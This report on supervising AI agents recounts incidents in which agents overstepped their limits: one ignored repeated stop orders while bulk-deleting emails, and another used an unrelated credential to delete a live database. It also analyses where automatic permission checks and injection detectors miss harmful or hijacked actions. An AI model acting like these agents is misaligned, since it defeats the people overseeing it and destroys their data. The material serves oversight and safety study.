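The screenshot she posted shows the agent running commands to delete old emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it, where she ended it, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

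Yue noticed the problem while it was happening and quickly made the right decision, but she did not have enough time to act, which is the last part of the time condition. She sent her orders to stop as chat messages, which worked only if the agent obeyed. A control that shuts down the program doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but hers was in another room. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". The practice run had also misled her, because the fault appeared only with a full-sized inbox. An employer who trains staff on small, tidy examples could give them the same false confidence.

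### PocketOS, April 2026

Even a stop control within reach would probably not have helped in the PocketOS case. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

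The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. ICAEW, the English accountancy institute, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing, though he doesn't mention this in his own post. Even someone watching would hardly have had time in nine seconds to read the command and realise what it would delete.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model can invent such reasons afterwards, but in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules.

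The two companies disagree about the credential. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. He says Railway offered no way to limit what a credential could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower credentials existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it from copies that had seemed to be gone, and Tom's Hardware confirmed the recovery.

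People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used a different route, which deleted data immediately, and Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to that route. Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes of the deletion, so the delay would have left him more than 47 hours to undo it.

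## Tests of automatic checks and built-in limits

Railway's 48-hour delay applies to any deletion, whatever caused it. An automatic check is harder to get right because it has to recognise a harmful command before the command runs. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists as the default for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

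### How auto mode works

In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps behind a decision like that:

1. When the agent reads a file or web page, a probe scans the text for attempts to hijack it. If the probe finds one, it adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust the text and go back to what the user asked for.
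2. Some actions pass without a check. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project, where version control lets the user review the changes.
3. Most other actions, including the attempt to publish the report, go to a separate AI model. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if the model still objects.
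5. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and brings in a person.

The checking model receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the model into a bad decision. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, so instructions planted in a web page don't reach the model. The model therefore lacks some context. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the model's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

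Anthropic found that adding the explanations and tool results to the check's input made it worse at catching overeager actions. Leaving out the user's messages as well as the explanations and tool results gave the fewest misses, but the check then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

### What it misses

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First filter alone | Both stages |
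|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. The first two rows together give a d′ of about 2.9 for the first filter and 3.6 for both stages, so the slower model separates harmful from harmless actions better and doesn't just change the threshold. The rough estimate of d′ for Anthropic's paid testers was 0.8.

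The 17% is probably about 9 misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of code changes without agreeing to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous cases and found far more misses than Anthropic had reported.

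The false-alarm rate may also be higher elsewhere, at least at first. By default, the check trusts only the agent's working folder and the code repository connected to it. Anthropic warns that the check will block routine actions, such as saving a file to the team's cloud storage, until someone adds that storage to the settings.

### Later tests, inside and outside Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published three further comparisons. In one, which used the flagged sessions described earlier, serious harm that the user hadn't requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). The gap appeared at every level of severity, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's threshold for "serious".

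The selection of flagged sessions remains a problem. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and an AI model graded the harm. If the check and the grader both mistook a vague request for permission, the check would have let the harm through and the grader would not have counted it.

For the second comparison, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

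The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that average includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the repairs. Anthropic doesn't report false alarms for the stronger version, so some of the gain could come from blocking more actions overall. The attacks were also more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

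The third comparison tested indirect prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a check | Attacks that succeeded with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | None |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. If the 0.09% covers the same three models as the zero, it comes from about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. OpenAI's check for Codex had a much larger visible effect, stopping about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

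Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not any of the agents in the table. CAISI's work showed that attacks can do much better when they are written for the model being tested. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### What is left for the supervisor

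At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode would block 40 of 10,000 harmless actions. A supervisor who spent 20 seconds on each blocked action would finish in about 13 minutes, compared with about 56 hours for all 10,000. If each blocked action took three minutes to understand, she would need two hours. In practice she would see fewer than 40, because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

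Her alarms would also be correct more often. If one further action is harmful and the check catches 83% of such actions, about 1 in 49 blocked actions would be harmful, compared with 1 in 560 alarms for the imaginary supervisor who reviewed everything herself.

But a reviewer who sees only blocked actions can't catch harmful ones that the check let through. She can only release blocked actions, and she may release a harmful one. If she refused harmful commands only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, the combined hit rate would fall from 83% to 11%. She would probably be more careful with 40 warnings than the testers were with a stream of routine prompts, but a company still shouldn't let her release every kind of action with a click.

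Anthropic has made some blocks harder to override. Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own prohibitions.

The supervisor could spend some of the time she saves reviewing actions that the check allowed. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of business customers, reviewing those 80 would take about 27 minutes. If she caught half of the harmful actions that the check missed, the overall miss rate would fall from 17% to 8.5%. But Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, and at that rate the overall miss rate would fall to 16%.

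A supervisor may also relax once an automatic check backs her up, as some of Li and colleagues' participants did after seeing alerts. A company may also give agents more work. At organisations that have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more sets of code changes, according to Anthropic, though this may be because the most active developers switched first. Extra work alone is unlikely to cancel the benefit for people who were approving by habit. The testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and the check missed 11%, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the check let through more than the testers did.

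A supervisor who catches 90% of harmful actions would immediately do worse by switching to a check that misses 17% of them. Anthropic acknowledges this, calling auto mode arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

A company can't tell whether its check is working from the number of actions it blocks, because some blocks may be false alarms. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include at least one block, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would have at least one block.

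### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox. It can read files, edit those in its own workspace and run local commands there without asking the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second agent can decide, in place of the user, whether Codex may go beyond those limits, for example to reach a website.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex completed 9,280 within the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If each request takes the user 20 seconds, the reviewer reduces the user's work from four hours for all 720 requests to one minute for three.

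Most of the reduction from 10,000 actions to 3 comes from the sandbox. With it, 93% of the actions need no review by people or software, and it would still confine the agent if the reviewer failed.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the checking model receives | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
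| When repeated blocks stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| False alarms | 0.4% of employees' actions | 0.9% of requests that employees had approved |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks caught | 94.3% of synthetic data theft | 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections |

The percentages can't show which check is better, because each company wrote its own tests. OpenAI's 99.3% also covers only some kinds of attack, and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious.

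OpenAI and Anthropic have made opposite choices about how much context to give their checks. OpenAI's reviewer can see where a job number came from and can look up missing facts, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. In Anthropic's tests, the extra context made its check worse at catching overeager actions. That result may not apply to OpenAI's reviewer, which uses a different model and different instructions.

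Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer is not a guarantee and that testers sometimes misled it. They also do not rely on it to catch a model that is deliberately hiding its aims.

In both products, the same developer makes the agent and the model that checks it, so the two may make the same mistakes. Anthropic's analysis of the cases its check missed is consistent with this. The agent had taken a vague request as permission, and the checking model made the same mistake without having read the agent's reasons. A checking model from another developer might misread different requests, but models trained on much the same text could still make many of the same errors.

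### False alarms on ordinary web pages

Auto mode's probe looks for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. This is difficult because ordinary web pages are full of instructions, such as "click here to continue". In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors confuse planted instructions with ordinary ones. They collected 38,675 pages containing injections, most of them found on real websites, and made a clean copy of each page. This meant a detector couldn't succeed by learning which kinds of site tend to contain attacks.

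The best general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of the clean pages, depending on the input format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 3.8% to 4.8%, but its published scores imply that it missed at least a fifth of the attacks, compared with about 4% for Astra. Much of the difference arises because Opus 5.5 required stronger evidence to flag a page.

Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on pairs of attacked and clean pages. It flagged 1.35% of the clean pages when it read their underlying code, and up to 7.4% in other text formats. The test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, so the model might do worse on new kinds of attack.

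Half of the pages in the test contained an attack, far more than in normal browsing. If an agent read 10,000 pages and 10 contained an injection, Astra would raise at least 1,380 false alarms at these rates, and the small model at least 135. A supervisor interrupted by every alarm would soon ignore them. Warning the agent instead is less disruptive, because it can treat the page more cautiously and carry on.

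A separate detector is useful even when the agent's own model is good at spotting attacks. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed it while carrying out a task.

OpenAI is more pessimistic about filters of this kind. It argues that they usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It proposes assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can do.

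### Limits that need no detection

OpenAI's model for this is a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software caps the refunds whether or not anyone spots the lie. The same reasoning works for an agent:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

With a cap of $500 a day, a manipulation that goes unnoticed for ten days costs the company at most $5,000. Halving the cap reduces the maximum loss as much as detecting the manipulation in half the time, and is much easier to do.

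Other limits restrict what an agent can reach, how soon its actions take effect or whether people can reverse them.

| Limit | Harm it can prevent or reduce | Harm it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, such as read-only access to a database | Deleted or altered records | Misuse of the data the agent is allowed to read |
| An isolated workspace with few files and approved websites | Damage to other files; data sent to strangers | Damage inside the workspace |
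| A cap on spending or on the number of actions | A large or rapid loss | Small losses that continue unnoticed |
| A forced delay before an action takes effect | Instant deletions and payments | Harm that nobody notices before the delay ends |
| Drafts that a person has to send | Messages and payments sent without human review | A convincing draft with something wrong in it |
| Undo and backups | Permanent loss of files and records | A leak, or a payment the bank can't recall |

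None of these would correct the recruiting agent's ranking. The agent needs to read the CVs and write a list, and it can do all the damage with only those permissions. A manager can undo a ranking, but only if she finds out it is wrong.

An isolated workspace has to restrict both files and network connections. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out the sensitive files it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could break out of the workspace and reach the network. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets the agent connect to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

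Restricting an agent's permissions can also let a company safely delegate more work to it. Anthropic observes that an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far more uses than one that can change live data. At PocketOS, a credential that could manage web addresses but not delete storage would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to notice the attempt. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a failure may become visible while an agent is running even though permissions that someone granted earlier caused it. In such cases, a supervisor who watches only the run starts looking for the problem too late.

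These limits have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the wider network don't work in them. Developers who find the limits annoying may switch them off. Forkast reports that isolation can also stop a company's security software from monitoring what the agent does, so the company needs a log from inside the workspace. Delays slow legitimate work as well, so they suit deletions and large payments better than routine edits.

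Because some risk remains, Willison looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This is the strongest protection in principle, but a mail agent can't work without access to mail. Companies can often split a task instead. One agent could read messages from strangers but not send anything, while another could send messages but read only text written by staff.

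### Finding the decisions a person should make

A check that can only allow or block an action is poorly suited to choices that are permissible but that users would want to make themselves. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied monitors that search an agent's work for such choices and show them to a person, along with the evidence.

In one example, an agent had to choose the "best-performing" setting for a program that sorts cases into two groups. One setting was right 70% of the time and found every case that mattered, while the other was right 80% of the time but found only a third of them. Without the monitor, the agent chose the second setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the monitor, it asked the user first. The user also chose the second setting, but a cancer clinic would probably choose the first.

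The monitor helped in all five examples the researchers tried, but they chose the examples based on known failures and ran each only once with the monitor and once without. Their larger tests are less encouraging. One used 100 real coding sessions, half of which contained a decision worth showing to the user. Three models read either the raw record of each session or a version that grouped each request with the agent's actions and replies.

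| Model | Hits and false alarms, raw record | Hits and false alarms, organised record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% and 88% | 94% and 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% and 40% | 58% and 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% and 36% | 54% and 16% |

Luna had a 90% hit rate, but it flagged almost everything. GLM-5.3 with the organised record did best, with a d′ of about 1.1. Organising the record helped all three models, but they also need better judgement. In every failure the researchers examined on real sessions in their main test, the model's input had included the relevant evidence.

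Suppose a supervisor is responsible for 200 sessions, 10 of which contain a decision she ought to make. Based on its rates, GLM-5.3 would send her about 36 sessions, which is much less to read than all 200. But those 36 would include only about 5 of the 10 that need her decision, and she would not be told about the others.

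## What trading rules, AI law and official guidance require

Stock-trading software was acting faster than its supervisors could check long before companies gave AI agents access to email and payments. Regulators have written detailed rules for it, some after expensive failures.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for during a 45-minute period, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

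The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A few days earlier, a technician had installed a new version on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new version reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function had relied on a counter to stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function, which no longer stopped when it should. When 212 small orders triggered it, it kept trading long after it had filled them, making more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

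Employees had warnings. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from.

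People therefore noticed the problem early and spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and doing it. They made things worse by removing the new version from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the trading, even if nobody yet understood the fault.

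Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together. If they built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have left the firm with a ninth of them. Staff could learn a rule like "disconnect first, investigate later", and following it would have helped a great deal that morning. But at the same rate, the account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Only software could have enforced the limit that quickly, and Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders.

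Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. A company whose agent deletes a database could easily make the same mistake by blocking only that command.

### The flash crash

Knight's software malfunctioned, but a program that worked as designed helped set off the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a collapse in prices across the market. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion according to Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*. According to the official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), the program matched its sales to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". So it sold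 faster when trading was heavy, even if few people really wanted to buy. The main share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast, according to the report's summary, reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices steadied, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, although the investor's program kept selling until 2:51. The pause didn't require anyone to find out what was wrong first. But a single recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it, and trading in individual shares was running into trouble at about the same moment.

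Regulators and exchanges nevertheless extended the idea. They soon proposed pausing trading in certain shares whenever the price moved 10% or more in five minutes, as Compliance Week reported. US markets later replaced that rule with price bands, which block trades outside a set range and can lead to a pause.

A company could use a similar trigger for its agents. If three agents tried to email the same unfamiliar address within five minutes, software could pause them all before anyone had recognised the planted text, and keep them paused until someone had checked what they had read.

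### Limits first, then people

The US rule that Knight broke, known as the market access rule, dates from November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that appear to have the wrong price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. The broker must keep these financial limits under its own control, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

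The market access rule was not enough on its own. It already applied to Knight in August 2012, and the firm later paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under it (SEC, 2013). Knight's own compliance review had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it did not cover what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that inspectors have continued to find firms without reasonable limits on orders.

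The EU's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm.

| Article | What the firm must have |
|---|---|
| 3 | Enough staff who understand the algorithms, with continuous training and regular evaluation of their skills |
| 8 | Limits on the number and value of orders, set before an algorithm goes live |
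| 12 | A "kill" function that immediately cancels any or all orders not yet executed |
| 15 | Automatic blocks on orders outside price, value and volume limits, and a shutdown after a set number of repeated executions |
| 16 | Real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds |

In the five seconds an alert can take, Knight's software, at its average rate, would have made about 7,400 trades and taken on $12 million of positions before anyone had begun to read the alert. The regulation therefore relies first on the automatic controls in Article 15. If those controls shut a system down for repeated executions, it stays off until a designated employee turns it on again.

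A trading firm may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. A company could apply the same rule to an agent's blocked payments, so that the employee waiting for a payment can't release it alone.

Firms must also test their controls every year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. A test at full load might reveal faults like the one in Summer Yue's agent, which behaved well on a small practice inbox but failed on her real one.

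### Where the comparison breaks

These controls transfer best to the parts of an agent's work that resemble orders. Every order has the same few fields, such as the share, the price and the quantity, so a firm can write one limit and apply it to millions of orders. Payments have an amount and a recipient, and data exports have a size and a destination, so a company can set similar limits on them. It could also copy the shutdown for repeated executions by switching an agent off after 20 deletions until a named employee restarts it, which would have saved most of Yue's emails.

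Many agent actions have no such fields. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder contains temporary files or customer records, and a ranking of job candidates contains no quantity that software could cap. A trading firm can also add up its exposure in dollars from moment to moment, but there is no common unit for a leaked record, a bad hire and a lost booking, so a company can't set a single limit on the harm its agents may do.

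The kill function is also less useful for agents. It cancels orders still waiting at an exchange, but many of an agent's actions take effect immediately, so there is nothing to cancel unless the company has imposed a delay. After its orders went through, Knight could still sell the shares it had bought, though at a loss, whereas a company can't undo the leak of a medical record.

Trading firms also staff monitoring differently. A trader in charge of an algorithm monitors it as part of the job, and someone who doesn't report to that trader monitors it too. An AI agent's supervisor usually set the task herself, wants it finished and has other work to do. An employer could add an independent check fairly cheaply by sending alerts from all its agents to someone in security who has no stake in whether any one task gets done.

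### What the AI Act asks of a supervisor

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets far fewer numerical requirements than the trading regulation and focuses on what a person must be able to do. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can supervise them effectively. It also lists the abilities a supervisor should have, some of which are hard to achieve when the system is an agent.

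| Ability in Article 14 | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | A manipulated ranking can look like any other |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Awareness gives her nothing to check the result against |
| Interpret the output correctly | The summary may omit the decisive step |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She has to know that it is wrong, and some actions are final |
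| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The harm may take only seconds |

Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system. A button that takes two minutes to reach might satisfy its wording but would be too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The Act is one of the few laws that name automation bias. It calls for supervisors to remain aware of this tendency, but the experiments on agents give little reason to think that awareness is enough.

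Article 26 covers the employer that uses the system, called the deployer in the Act. The employer must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The article doesn't require the employer to measure whether its supervisors catch problems, so a course that has no effect on how many problems they catch could still satisfy the training requirement.

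Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their purpose. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify agents that screen and rank job applicants as high-risk. They generally don't classify coding agents that way, or accounting agents unless they assess creditworthiness. So the duties cover a recruiting agent, whose mistakes affect people's rights, but a company would usually have to protect itself from an agent that could empty its account or delete its database.

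Employers also have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. In 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Article 4 is broader. The original version, which began to apply in February 2025, required providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training. Employers should check the amended wording to see whether the original duty still applies. This matters less for those who supervise high-risk systems, because Article 26 has its own training requirement.

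Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because agents are meant to work largely without people. They also argue that the Act treats an AI system as a product whose risks stay fairly stable after its release. In one of their examples, an assessment at one office would have predicted little about how the same system behaved at another. Anthropic let its Claude model run a vending business, which did much better in Anthropic's offices once it had better tools and a second agent as its "CEO". The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation.

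The Act may still address agents through its technical standards and official guidance. Nannini and colleagues expect that any standard for human oversight will have to address systems that take many steps alone. But in early 2026 most of the relevant standards were still drafts, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could teach an agent to evade oversight, a problem that better instructions for supervisors wouldn't solve.

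### Official guidance on agents

Among the other governments that have published advice for agents, Singapore gives the most detail on supervision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale. It recommends requiring a person's approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. In one arrangement it describes, the agent needs approval before writing to a database or making any payment. In a looser one, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

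That fits the evidence on approval fatigue, but the employer still has the difficult job of deciding what counts as high-stakes. The recruiting agent's ranking can be reversed until the company rejects the other candidates, so the checkpoint should come before the rejection emails go out.

IMDA also wants employers to audit their supervisors regularly to check whether oversight still works. The May 2026 version adds monitoring of how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. Override rates have the same weakness as Claude Code's 97% approval rate. Response times are a little more informative. At 238 words a minute, a 40-word request takes about ten seconds to read, so someone who approves it after two seconds hasn't read it all. A slow response is much weaker evidence, since the person may have been away from the desk. An audit would need to include planted faults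 to find out what supervisors catch.

IMDA distinguishes between informing people and teaching them. At a minimum, users should know what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for. Employers should then consider training that helps staff supervise agents effectively and keep their own professional skills. The concern about keeping skills is similar to Bainbridge's worry that operators lose the ability to do the work themselves.

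National cyber security agencies put more weight on restricting agents. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechInformed reports that the agencies warn organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advise starting with low-risk tasks. The NSA also calls rigorous monitoring and human oversight essential.

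Starting with low-risk tasks lets staff learn how an agent fails while its mistakes do little harm, but it can also lead them to trust the agent too much. After six months of approving harmless calendar entries, a supervisor may approve the agent's first payment just as readily. The employer should therefore review her training and the agent's limits each time it expands the agent's access.

### Who takes the blame

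A checkpoint also creates a record with someone's name on it. If a supervisor approves a fraudulent payment, the log will show her approval, even if she could not have detected the fraud from what was on her screen. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

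Shi and DiFranzo (2026) apply a similar criticism to agents in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They argue that a good log can become a substitute for accountability if it leaves users to find errors when it is too late to prevent them. Of the 63 public documents about agents they examined, mostly research papers, 40 clearly described how the agent's use of tools was managed and 37 clearly described records of its actions. Only 6 made clear where someone could step in, 4 described an independent check and 2 explained how to repair the damage. An employer who reads such documents before buying an agent will therefore learn more about its capabilities than about how to stop it. However, Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and a product may have controls that no public document mentions.

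The usual argument for making someone answerable is that people harmed by an agent would otherwise have nobody to claim from. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. It cites a Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper proposes registering every agent to an identified legal person, a much larger project than the argument for accountability requires.

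A legal person can be a company, though, so the need for accountability doesn't justify blaming the employee who clicked "approve". Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not authorise an agent of this kind without measures that limit its authority and allow the company to revoke it. The SEC likewise brought its Knight case against the firm, not the technician who missed a server, and criticised Knight for having nobody check the technician's work.

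Some personal responsibility is still reasonable, because a supervisor has less reason to read requests if she knows nobody will ask about her approvals. But she should answer only for what she had a fair chance to prevent. If a request showed a stranger's address and waited for her answer, it is fair to ask why she approved it. Nobody could fairly blame someone watching the screen for failing to stop a nine-second deletion, but a company can ask who gave the agent access to a credential that could delete live data.

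A supervisor also needs the power to act on what she sees. Article 26 of the AI Act requires supervisors to have authority as well as training, and the EU's trading regulation requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. If an employer makes one person responsible for a dozen agents and won't let her pause them or reduce their number, the employer bears most of the responsibility for what she misses.
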